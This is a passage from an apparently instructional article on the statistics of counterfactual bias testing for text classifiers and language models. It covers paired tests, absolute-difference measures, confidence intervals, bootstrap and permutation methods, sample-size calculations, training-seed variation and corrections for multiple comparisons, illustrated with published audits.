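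Neither test shows whether the gap is large enough to matter. If every difference in the example were a tenth of its size, the mean gap would fall to 0.003, but *t* would still be 3.74. A common measure of effect size, the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, has the same problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answer surveys in place of people, notes that a model which shifts every answer by the same small amount gets a large value on this measure. It therefore also compares the average shift with how much the answers of 263 real people varied. For a classifier, the gap in the score's own units is the number to report first, because an operator can compare it with the threshold.

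### The 219 systems of 2018

Kiritchenko and Mohammad ran the first large test of this kind on the 219 competition entries from 50 teams. Each entry predicted either one emotion (anger, fear, joy or sadness) or how positive the writer felt.

The corpus has 144 sentence frames, each a template with its emotion word, if any, filled in. For gender, they compared eleven pairs of scores in every frame. Ten pairs came from the matched phrases, and one came from the average scores for female and male names. Each system therefore had 11 × 144 = 1,584 gender pairs. For race, they compared the average score for twenty African American names with the average score for twenty European American names, which gave one pair per frame, or 144 pairs.

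They then ran two paired t-tests on each system, one for gender and one for race. To keep false positives rare across the 438 tests, they called a gap significant only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

| Score predicted | Systems | Gender: no significant gap | Gender: female higher | Gender: male higher | Race: no significant gap | Race: African American higher | Race: European American higher |
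|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 46 | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 46 | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 45 | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 46 | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Positive feeling | 36 | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

By their count, 75% to 86% of the systems had a significant gender gap, depending on the task. Significant race gaps were even more common. Most systems predicted more anger, fear and sadness for sentences with African American names, and more joy and positive feeling for those with European American names. The gender results were more mixed, but systems more often gave higher fear scores to sentences about men and higher joy scores to sentences about women.

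Among systems with a significant gap, the average difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad reported that the largest difference on any single pair was 0.34. That figure cannot include the lowest-ranked system, which they left out of their plots for the emotion tasks and whose differences ranged from −1 to 1. They said that whether a consistent gap of 0.03 would do harm depends on the application.

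Race gaps were significant more often than gender gaps, even though the individual differences were smaller. When predicting positive feeling, the range of a system's differences reached 0.57 for gender but only 0.15 for race. This is probably because each race comparison averages twenty names on each side, which reduces the effect of any one name, while most gender comparisons set one phrase against another.

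The number of pairs also affects whether a gap is significant. When Kiritchenko and Mohammad repeated the gender test on the neutral sentences alone, each system had only 44 pairs, and the number of systems with a significant gap fell from 167 to 29, though the differences were no smaller. The full test may overstate the evidence because it treats 1,584 pairs from eleven templates as independent.

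To see whether the training tweets alone could cause a gap, the researchers also tested a simple system trained only on which words appeared in those tweets. It too showed small gaps for gender and race. Most entrants also used other resources, such as emotion dictionaries or models trained on large text collections, and the study could not separate the effects of these resources.

*No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) later tested four small open language models on the corpus, and all four gave marginally higher emotion scores to sentences about women. Results for race differed between models. One consistently gave higher scores to European American names, while another gave marginally higher scores to African American names for every emotion.

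### When positive and negative differences cancel

The results for anger suggest that the systems without a significant gap treated women and men less alike than the systems with one. Kiritchenko and Mohammad separated the pairs in which the female version scored higher from those in which it scored lower, and averaged each set.

| Anger systems | Number | Average difference when the female version scored higher | Average difference when it scored lower |
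|---|---|---|---|
| No significant gap | 12 | 0.042 | −0.043 |
| Female significantly higher | 21 | 0.019 | −0.014 |
| Male significantly higher | 13 | 0.010 | −0.017 |

Changing the gender moved the score by about 0.042 in the systems that passed, and by 0.010 to 0.019 in those that failed. The systems that passed were more sensitive to gender on individual sentences, but the rises and falls cancelled in the average. Their scores also varied more from pair to pair, which increases the standard error and makes any remaining gap harder to detect. The pattern was the same for fear, joy and sadness, but for positive feeling the differences were about equally large in systems with and without a significant gap.

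Most of the systems that passed had ranked poorly in the competition. A classifier whose scores change erratically with small changes in wording can therefore pass a test of mean scores more easily than an accurate classifier with a small, consistent bias.

Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out and hide a systematic stereotype. Suppose a model scores the same CV for four jobs, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. The woman's score minus the man's is 0.20 for nursery teacher, 0.10 for receptionist, −0.15 for electrician and −0.15 for engineer. The mean gap is zero, but a woman who applies to be an engineer still scores 0.15 lower than a man with the same CV, and the higher score she would have received for nursery teacher doesn't help her.

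| Measure | Eight templates | Four jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.033 | 0.15 |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.023 | 0.18 |
| Lowest and highest difference | −0.01 and 0.06 | −0.15 and 0.20 |

### Measures that do not cancel

The mean absolute difference ignores the sign of each difference before averaging:

$$
\text{mean absolute difference} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|s(a_i) - s(b_i)\bigr|.
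$$

Garg and colleagues used a version of the mean absolute difference for identity terms. Jentzsch and Turan report it beside the ordinary mean difference for 63 classifiers of film reviews. They made a female and a male version of each review by swapping gendered words from a list. For one classifier built on ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, the mean difference was 0.0002 and the mean absolute difference was 0.0093, more than forty times as large. Both are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, but 57 of the 63 classifiers had a highly statistically significant gap, which Jentzsch and Turan attribute partly to the large number of reviews.

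A tester who swaps more than two terms can report the range of scores for each sentence, which is the highest score minus the lowest. In an example from Prabhakaran and colleagues, "I hate" followed by a singer's name received a toxicity score of 0.90 for Justin Timberlake, 0.80 for Katy Perry, 0.74 for Taylor Swift and 0.69 for Rihanna, a range of 0.21. Across their real comments, the range averaged between 0.10 and 0.12, while the average effect of any one name in the Reddit comments was only between about −0.02 and 0.03. The range tends to grow as the tester adds names, so ranges are comparable only between tests with the same number of names.

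A small change in score can move a candidate past several others in a ranking. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) tested a method of matching candidates to jobs. The average score shifts were within their tolerance for every demographic change, but the mean absolute change in rank produced borderline results.

Random noise increases all these measures. A model whose scores vary between runs will have a mean absolute difference above zero even if gender has no effect on its scores. The tester therefore needs a baseline, such as the mean absolute difference between two runs on identical texts.

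In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) used five language models to assign emergency patients an urgency level from 1 to 5, based on 9,346 pairs of descriptions that differed only in the patient's gender and first name. With Nemotron-3-Super, the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points, but the level changed in 43.8% of pairs. When the researchers removed the name, age and gender, which should make the two descriptions identical, the level changed in 63.5% of pairs. The 43.8% is therefore weak evidence that the model was responding to gender in opposite directions that cancelled out.

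Their results for DeepSeek-V3.1 show that the direction of the changes also matters. The level changed in 12.0% of pairs with the patient's details and 11.9% without them, so counting the changes alone would not have revealed a gender bias. But with the details included, the model gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. Without them, the ratio was 1.00.

In *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026), language models summarised the same CV under eight names, one for each combination of four racial or ethnic groups and two genders. Another model then scored the candidate from 1 to 10. When GPT-4o-mini scored candidates from only the summary's evaluative sentence, its average scores did not differ significantly between the eight groups. But the highest and lowest scores for the same candidate were 0.74 points apart on average, compared with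 0.53 when it scored them from the CV itself. The gap was at least two points for 14.0% of candidates, compared with 5.4% when scored from the CV.

Nghiem and colleagues argue that this is unfair even if no group loses on average, because a candidate's result depends on an irrelevant name. They also reran the summaries with the same name. Of the cases in which a new name changed the wording most, 72% to 88% also varied unusually widely between these reruns, so most of the instability affected CVs that the models already summarized inconsistently.

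Averaging repeated scores before taking the absolute value of the gap can reduce the effect of noise. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) calculates the average gap for each combination of model, scenario and language, then averages the absolute values of those gaps to compare the size of bias across religious appearance, gender and race.

### A table of paired scores

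When a classifier gives only a few possible scores, a table can show every pair. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 100 pairs, scoring negative as 1, neutral as 2 and positive as 3.

| | Female version: negative | Female version: neutral | Female version: positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Male version: negative** | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| **Male version: neutral** | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| **Male version: positive** | 5 | 0 | 30 |

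In 85 pairs, both versions receive the same label. The female version scores one point higher in ten pairs and two points lower, a complete reversal, in five, so the mean gap is zero. A developer would probably want to look at the five reversals in the table first.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Beyond English*, used such tables alongside the mean and variance of the paired differences. They worked with native speakers to adapt the 2018 templates into Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and German, and kept English for comparison. They tested for gender bias in all five languages and for racial or anti-immigrant bias in all but Chinese.

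The classifiers were trained on Amazon reviews to rate a text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Some were simple programs that counted words, and others were built on BERT models pretrained on large text collections. The researchers subtracted the score for the minority or female version from the score for the other version, so a positive gap meant bias against the minority or women.

The researchers shaded the area around zero on their charts that covers 3% of the possible range. Its edge is an average gap of 0.12 points, which they describe as equivalent to the largest possible change in three out of a hundred pairs, or a one-point change in twelve out of a hundred. They call the 3% "an arbitrary choice" and warn that a gap inside the shaded area may still be unacceptable, because what counts as no bias depends on the application.

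The word-counting classifiers had the largest gaps in every language, though these were often against men. Gaps also tended to be smaller in English than in the other four languages. Some differences were visible in the tables but not in the averages. In Japanese, the word-counting classifier often changed its rating from neutral to very negative for the minority version of a sentence, while the BERT classifier made many smaller changes. In German, the word-counting classifier's ratings went from very positive to very negative, and the BERT classifier's ratings mostly went from neutral to negative.

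Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that the BERT classifiers were much less biased. In German, part of the apparent improvement came from changes cancelling out, because the BERT classifier also made more changes in favour of the minority, which reduced its average gap. But its individual changes were also milder.

The choice of terms may also have affected the race results. In German, the researchers compared "dem Türken" (the Turkish man) with "ihm" (him), which stood for the majority group, so only one version mentions a nationality. A third version with another nationality would help show how much of the gap is specific to Turkish people.

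## Putting a confidence interval around the gap

The gap of 0.03 in the eight-template example is an estimate of the true gap over all the templates the tester might have written. Eight other templates would probably have given a slightly different estimate. A confidence interval uses the standard error to put a range around the estimate.

*A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Angelina Wang, 2026) gives advice for people who audit AI systems. Its first rule is to report an interval and the number of examples in each group with every estimate.

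### What a 95% interval means

For counterfactual pairs, the usual 95% interval is

$$
\bar d \;\pm\; t^{*}_{n-1}\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}},
$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean difference, $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of independent differences. The fraction is the standard error. The multiplier $t^{*}$ comes from a standard table. It is close to 1.96 in large samples and higher in small ones, because a few differences give only a rough idea of how much differences vary. With eight templates it is 2.365, so the interval is

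$$
0.03 \pm 2.365 \times 0.0080 \approx 0.011 \text{ to } 0.049.
$$

The "95%" describes the procedure. If the tester repeated the whole test many times with new templates and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true gap.

Wang warns against two misreadings of a 95% interval. It does not mean that the true gap has a 95% probability of lying between 0.011 and 0.049, or that 95% of individual sentences have a difference in that range. In the example, only four of the eight do. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that the first reading is correct for a Bayesian credible interval. To calculate one, the tester must assume, before seeing any data, how likely each possible value of the gap is.

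A 95% interval that excludes zero corresponds to a t-test with a p-value below 5%. The interval also shows how large or small the gap could plausibly be.

The confidence interval assumes that the templates are a random sample. Miller treats test questions as draws from an infinite, unseen population, but testers write the sentences that occur to them. If those are all short remarks about relatives, the interval applies at best to other short remarks about relatives. No formula can correct for a test set that differs from the texts the classifier will receive.

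### Texts that do not come in pairs

A tester who compares natural comments about women with natural comments about men has two independent samples, often of different sizes. Welch's interval for the difference between their means is

$$
(\bar s_A - \bar s_B) \;\pm\; t^{*}\sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}},
$$

where $\bar s_A$ and $\bar s_B$ are the mean scores, $s_A$ and $s_B$ the standard deviations, and $n_A$ and $n_B$ the numbers of texts. Statistical software works out the multiplier, which is again close to 2 unless the samples are small. Wang recommends Welch's version as the default because it does not assume that both groups' scores vary equally.

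If the female and male scores in the example had come from unrelated sentences, the standard error would be 0.144 and the interval would run from about −0.28 to 0.34. Because that interval includes zero, the test could not establish which group scores higher.

Two groups' separate confidence intervals can overlap even when the interval for the gap between their means excludes zero, so the common practice of checking for overlap can mislead. Suppose a tester scores 800 comments about women, with a mean of 0.34, and 800 about men, with a mean of 0.31, and each mean has a standard error of 0.01. The separate 95% intervals, 0.320 to 0.360 and 0.290 to 0.330, overlap, so the tester might conclude that the gap could be chance. But the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.01^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.014$, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.002 to 0.058, which excludes zero.

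Checking whether the two means' 95% confidence intervals overlap can miss a significant gap, because it adds the two standard errors, while the errors of independent samples partly offset each other. When both means have the same standard error, the intervals stop overlapping only at a gap of 3.92 standard errors, but a gap of 2.77 is already significant at the 5% level.

Checking whether the separate intervals overlap is even less reliable with paired scores. In the eight-template example, the intervals are about 0.10 to 0.58 for the female terms and 0.07 to 0.55 for the male terms. They overlap almost completely, even though the interval for the gap excludes zero. Wang's rule is to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

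### Systems that answer only yes or no

For a system that either flags a text or doesn't, the gap is a difference between two rates. In Wang's hypothetical example, a system selects 12 of 40 cases in group A (30%) and 80 of 200 in group B (40%). The gap is −10 percentage points, its standard error is about 8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about −26 to 6 points. The data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one. Wang suggests collecting more evidence and considering whether the possible harm justifies precautions in the meantime.

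The standard formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. If a classifier flags none of 20 harmless sentences about Muslims, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 20 sentences are too few to show that the classifier never flags such sentences. For a single rate, Wang recommends the Wilson interval, as do Bowyer and colleagues. In this example, it runs from 0% to 16%.

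Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests in which they knew the true rate. With 100 yes-or-no results, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer results.

For a gap between two rates, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that takes a few lines of code. The tester draws thousands of plausible values for each group's rate from a Beta distribution, which describes how likely each rate is given the counts. The tester then subtracts one group's values from the other's and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. For Wang's example, this gives about −24 to 7 points, close to the standard formula's result.

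### Why 400 rows can be worth only eight

Suppose the tester fills each of the eight templates with 50 pairs of female and male names, and every pair gives the same difference that its template gave before. The spreadsheet has 400 rows, but the mean gap is still 0.03. If the tester treats the rows as independent, the standard error falls from 0.0080 to 0.0011 and the interval shrinks to between 0.028 and 0.032.

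This interval is far too narrow. After seeing the result for the first pair of names in "I had lunch with [person] today", the tester could have predicted the results for the other 49. Those 49 pairs add evidence that the choice of name doesn't matter, but none about how the classifier would treat a ninth template. If the tester wrote eight new templates, the mean gap could easily be 0.02 or 0.04, both well outside the interval. Wang makes the same point with ten templates repeated 100 times each, which are not 1,000 independent data points.

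The simplest solution is to average the differences within each template and calculate the interval from the eight averages, which gives 0.011 to 0.049 again. Wang advises reporting the number of templates as well as the number of rows.

A tester can also keep all the rows and use a clustered standard error, which allows for related rows. Miller's version for paired differences is

$$
\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(d_{ci} - \bar d)\Bigr)^{2}},
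$$

where $d_{ci}$ is difference $i$ in template $c$ and $n$ is the total number of rows. Adding up the deviations within a template before squaring them means that deviations in the same direction reinforce each other, while unrelated ones tend to cancel. For the 400 rows, the formula gives 0.0075. This is slightly less than 0.0080 because the formula has no correction for a small number of templates.

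Clustering matters more when the related rows are more similar. Miller compared clustered and unclustered standard errors on three tests of language models. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages. It was only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which compares research ideas written by language models, found that allowing for clusters made its intervals 11% to 27% wider but did not change the ranking of the models. Bias templates can be an extreme case, because the sentences within a cluster differ by only a word or two.

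Rows can also be related in more than one way. In *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), an audit of document search systems, the tests share name pairs, professions and templates. The audit therefore calculates separate intervals by resampling each of these. Some intervals are based on only three to eight clusters, and one condition has a single template, which is too few for a meaningful template interval.

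### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data the tester already has. For templates, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the average difference for each template.
2. Draw templates at random from the test set until you have as many as it contains. Put each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences of the templates drawn, and record the result.
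4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you have 10,000 results.
5. Sort the results and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

To bootstrap the gap between two independent samples, the tester resamples each group separately and records the difference between the two averages. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, recommends 10,000 repetitions so that two people analysing the same data get nearly the same answer. Resampling individual rows instead of templates makes the confidence interval too narrow.

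For the eight templates, the bootstrap interval is about 0.015 to 0.044, roughly a quarter narrower than the interval from the formula, but it is less trustworthy. As Hesterberg explains, the bootstrap slightly underestimates the standard error in small samples, and the simple version above ignores the uncertainty in that standard error. With ten observations from a bell curve, these two faults together make a 95% interval miss the true mean about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

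Wang calls the bootstrap a good default, but Hesterberg says that it suits large samples better than small ones, contrary to how some people use it. With fewer than about 20 templates, the t interval on the template averages is the safer choice for a mean gap. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups, if there are enough templates.

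It also helps to check whether the result depends on a single template. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) resamples by template and also recalculates the gap with each template removed in turn. In the eight-template example, the gap stays between 0.026 and 0.036 whichever template the tester removes.

### The permutation test, step by step

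A permutation test produces a p-value without assuming a bell curve. If the classifier treats the two groups alike, the labels "female" and "male" are arbitrary, and swapping them within a template only reverses the sign of the difference. For paired texts:

1. Calculate the average difference for each template and the overall gap.
2. Toss a coin for each template. If it lands heads, reverse the sign of that template's difference. Treat all the pairs from one template together.
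3. Average the differences and record the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until you have 9,999 results.
5. Count the results that are at least as far from zero as the real gap. Add one to the count and divide by 10,000. This is the p-value.

The extra one counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. For independent samples, the tester pools all the texts and randomly splits them into two groups of the original sizes. Wang warns that this can be misleading if the groups' texts also differ in other ways, such as topic. In that case, shuffling the labels only among comparable texts is better.

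With eight templates, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways for the coins to land, so the tester can check them all. Six of them give an average at least 0.03 from zero, so the p-value is 6/256, or 2.3%. The t-test gave 0.7%. Both are below 5%, but the permutation test makes it easier to see how little evidence eight templates provide. With five templates, the p-value could not be lower than 2/32, or 6.25%, even if all five differences had the same sign.

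### An interval that makes fewer assumptions

The t interval relies on averages roughly following a bell curve. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (Ethayarajh, 2020) proposes an interval that does not need this assumption. It applies to any measure of bias that can be written as a difference in the average value of a cost function.

The tester first chooses a cost function, which assigns each example a cost between 0 and some maximum $C$. To compare error rates, the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. To compare false positive rates, the tester uses the same costs but includes only harmless texts. The groupwise disparity $\delta$ is the expected cost for group A minus the expected cost for group B.

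Each example then makes a contribution to the estimate. This is its cost divided by its group's share of the data, with a minus sign for group B. If the groups are equally large, a wrong answer contributes +2 or −2 and a right answer contributes 0. The average of all the contributions, $\bar\delta$, estimates the disparity. Bernstein's inequality, a theorem about averages of independent, bounded quantities, limits how often this estimate can be off by more than an amount $t$:

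$$
\Pr\bigl[\,|\bar\delta - \delta| > t\,\bigr] \;\le\; 2\,e^{-n t^{2}/D}, \qquad D = 2\sigma^{2} + \frac{2Ct}{3\gamma}.
$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the contributions and $\gamma$ is the smaller group's minimum share of the data. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $t$ gives a 95% interval of $\bar\delta \pm t$. The interval widens when there are fewer examples, when the contributions vary more or when one group is rare.

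Ethayarajh tested the method on MNLI, a language dataset with ten genres of text, using the genres in place of demographic groups. The test compared genres by the share of human annotators who disagreed with the official label, so the full dataset gave the true gap between genres. Even with samples of 100 examples, the 95% intervals contained the true gap every time. This means the intervals are reliable but wider than necessary, since a 95% interval should miss about one time in twenty.

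### How many examples a five-point gap needs

Ethayarajh also used the inequality to ask how large a test set must be. The example is a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. The system is five percentage points more accurate when a sentence fits a gender stereotype, such as a female nurse, than when it doesn't. For the interval around this gap to exclude zero, the number of examples must satisfy

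$$
n > \frac{\left(2\sigma^2 + \frac{2C}{3\gamma}\bar\delta\right)\left(-\ln\frac{1-\rho}{2}\right)}{\bar\delta^2}.
$$

| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar\delta$ | Estimated gap | 0.05 |
| $\rho$ | Confidence level | 0.95 |
| $C$ | Highest possible cost of one example | 1 |
| $\gamma$ | Smaller group's minimum share of the data | 0.5 |
| $\sigma^2$ | Variance of the contributions | 4 |

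With these values,

$$
n > \frac{(8 + 0.067) \times 3.689}{0.0025} \approx 11{,}903.
$$

This is 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, which had 3,160 examples and was then the largest dataset for the purpose. By the same calculation, WinoBias could establish only gaps of at least 9.75 points. Ethayarajh concluded that existing datasets were too small to identify any but the most egregious biases.

These figures depend heavily on the variance of 4, the highest possible value. Since a wrong answer contributes +2 or −2 and a right one 0, the variance is four times the overall error rate, minus the square of the gap. It reaches 4 only if the system gets every example wrong, but such a system is equally inaccurate for both groups, so it cannot have a five-point gap.

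The table repeats the calculation with more realistic error rates. The last column uses the normal approximation, $n = 1.96^2\sigma^2/\bar\delta^2$, which is reasonable for samples this large.

| Overall error rate | Variance | Examples needed, Bernstein | Examples needed, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (Ethayarajh's assumption) | 4 | 11,903 | about 6,150 |
| 20% | 0.80 | about 2,450 | about 1,230 |
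| 10% | 0.40 | about 1,270 | about 610 |

Changing the method roughly halves the required sample size, while assuming a 10% error rate instead of the maximal variance cuts it by about nine-tenths. At that error rate, WinoBias is large enough to establish a five-point gap by either method, and a gap of about 3.1 points even with Bernstein's inequality.

Both methods assume independent examples, so 610 sentences from a handful of templates would not be enough. The calculation also assumes the estimated gap will be exactly five points. If the true gap is five points, about half of all tests will produce a smaller estimate, and the confidence interval from a test of the minimum size will then include zero.

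A tester who is planning a new test should therefore use Miller's formula, which includes the chance of success. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap of true size $\delta$ at the 5% significance level, the number of independent pairs is

$$
n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,s_d^2}{\delta^2}.
$$

This leaves out random variation between runs on the same text, which Miller covers with further terms. With the standard deviation of 0.0227 from the eight-template example, detecting a true gap of 0.01 takes about 41 templates, and detecting a gap of 0.005 takes four times as many. Adding names to each template helps only if it reduces the variation between template averages, which it can't do when all the names give the same result.

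### What the interval leaves out

Resampling by template shows how much the gap might change with other templates of the same kind, but not with other trigger words. The interval of 0.011 to 0.049 comes from family terms, and a test with first names could give a very different gap. A tester with many names can resample the names as well, but if the names all come from the same published list, the interval will not cover differences between lists.

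The confidence interval also doesn't account for the effect of wording that all the examples share, such as the prompt that asks a language model for a score. In *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a bias test in English and Bangla, GPT-4.1-mini's bias score in English ranged from 0.264 to 0.475 across three wordings of the prompt. The direction of the bias never changed, but the ranking of models did. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, though a change in the software that ran the model may have contributed.

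Gaps between paired texts may be more stable than the scores themselves. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) had a language model rate 5,280 texts on scales from 0 to 3, then repeated the ratings with a paraphrased prompt. Average ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.27 points, but all four paired demographic differences kept their direction. This gives some confidence in the sign of a gap, but less in its size. But when Seshadri and colleagues changed the test sentences themselves, the verdict changed for about a third of the new versions.

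The third omission is the randomness of training. Developers start training from a random seed, a number that determines, for example, the order in which the model sees its training texts. Two classifiers that differ only in their seed can be equally accurate and still have different biases.

Baldini, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Your fairness may vary*, trained toxicity classifiers with several random seeds. They compared the false positive rate and the share of toxic texts caught between texts that mention a sensitive topic, such as religion, and texts that don't, and used the larger gap as their measure of bias. They found that this measure can vary even more between seeds than accuracy does.

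A larger test set does not reduce the variation between training seeds. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recognition system with six seeds. For Black speakers, the group it served worst, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds, while the bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. In a separate comparison of accents, they increased the number of test recordings from 2,333 to 8,998. The bootstrap interval became nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed. Although this study tested speech recognition, the same reasoning applies to text classifiers, because more test data makes the measurement of one trained system more precise without showing how much the result would change with another seed.

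Whether the training seed matters depends on the claim. An auditor who tests a classifier already in use can ignore the seed, because users encounter only that classifier. A developer who claims that a training method produces unbiased classifiers has to train several with different seeds and test them all. Someone who retrains a classifier every month has to test each new version.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, provide a method for testing claims about training. They trained 25 copies of BERT with different seeds and measured how closely each copy's choice of pronouns for an occupation followed the real share of women in that job. The correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the copies. Their Multi-Bootstrap resamples the seeds and the test examples together. When they compared two ways of reducing the bias, the p-value for the difference was 0.005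 when they resampled only the seeds, 0.053 when they resampled only the examples, and 0.132 when they resampled both.

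## Comparing many groups at once

Two groups have only one gap to test, but the 51 identity terms in Dixon and colleagues' template set form 1,275 pairs. Even if a classifier treated every term alike, testing all the pairs at the 5% level would produce about 64 statistically significant gaps on average. Comparing each term only with the overall mean would still produce two or three.

A single Friedman test is enough to check whether the terms differ at all. It ranks the terms within each template and checks whether some consistently rank higher than others. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, ran it on two sentiment classifiers for seven attributes, including religion, age and disability. They found significant differences for every attribute in both classifiers, even for nationality, where the differences were small. The test does not show which terms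 are responsible, so most testers also test each term.

### Two ways to correct for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/10 = 0.005 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. Kiritchenko and Mohammad applied this correction to their 438 tests.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results it flags. For $m$ tests and a chosen rate $q$:

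1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value in position $k$ a limit of $kq/m$.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is within its limit.
4. Flag that result and every result above it in the list.

Suppose a tester sets $q$ to 5% and compares the scores of sentences about ten occupations with those of the same sentences about "a person". This example uses the following invented p-values.

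| Position | Term | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | janitor | 0.0010 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | dancer | 0.0053 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | soldier | 0.0170 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | cashier | 0.0190 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | politician | 0.0240 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | farmer | 0.0410 | 0.005 | 0.030 |
| 7 | nurse | 0.1100 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| 8 | teacher | 0.2700 | 0.005 | 0.040 |
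| 9 | pilot | 0.5200 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| 10 | dentist | 0.8100 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Without a correction, six terms are significant. With the Bonferroni correction, only "janitor" is. Benjamini-Hochberg flags the five terms with the smallest p-values, because the fifth, "politician", is the last whose p-value is within its limit. The five include "soldier", whose p-value is above its own limit but smaller than that of "politician".

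Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never flags fewer results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it also flags "dancer", because its p-value of 0.0053 is below 0.05/9, or about 0.0056.

Bonferroni and Holm suit a short list of comparisons where any false alarm would be harmful, such as a public claim that a classifier penalises a named group. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening dozens of terms to find ones worth examining further. *Talent or Luck?* (2025), a study of bias in language models, uses Benjamini-Hochberg for its main results and Holm as a stricter check, which fewer results pass. Wang suggests choosing a few primary comparisons in advance, correcting those, and treating the rest as exploratory until new data confirm them.

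Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use one correction for multiple comparisons to flag possible problems and a stricter one to certify that a classifier works adequately for a group. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, for 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. To flag groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above the overall rate, they limited the false discovery rate to 10%. For certification, they require confidence bounds that hold for all groups at once, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag.

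A large test set can make trivial gaps statistically significant even after a correction. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether each gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, and then applies Benjamini-Hochberg. With a tolerance of 0.02, a gap whose lower confidence bound is 0.01 counts as a real difference but not a violation.

Tang and colleagues prove their guarantee for groups that do not overlap. Template tests reuse the same sentences for every term, so their results are related, and Benjamini-Hochberg is most reliable when tests are independent or related in certain positive ways. Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests are related, although it is stricter than necessary when they are. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends Bonferroni only for independent groups.

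The tester also has to decide which tests to correct together. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, applied the Holm correction separately to 72 tests of violent content and 96 tests of unequal decisions. Each set has at most a 5% chance of containing a false positive, so the chance of one in either set could be as high as 10%. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrected its tests of individual words within each comparison, but not across models, measures or its nine subject areas. It therefore treats patterns across subject areas as descriptive.

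### Why the spread between groups looks too large

Testers often summarise many groups by the difference between the highest and lowest mean scores. Suppose 20 terms have the same true mean, and each is estimated independently with a standard error of 0.02. Some estimates will be too high and others too low, so the expected difference between the highest and lowest is about 0.075. It would be about 0.047 with five terms and 0.090 with 50.

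An ordinary significance test is not valid for the two extreme terms, because the tester chose them after seeing the scores. The standard error of a difference between two terms is 0.028, so the test gives a p-value of about 0.008 for a gap of 0.075. That p-value would be valid if the tester had chosen the terms beforehand.

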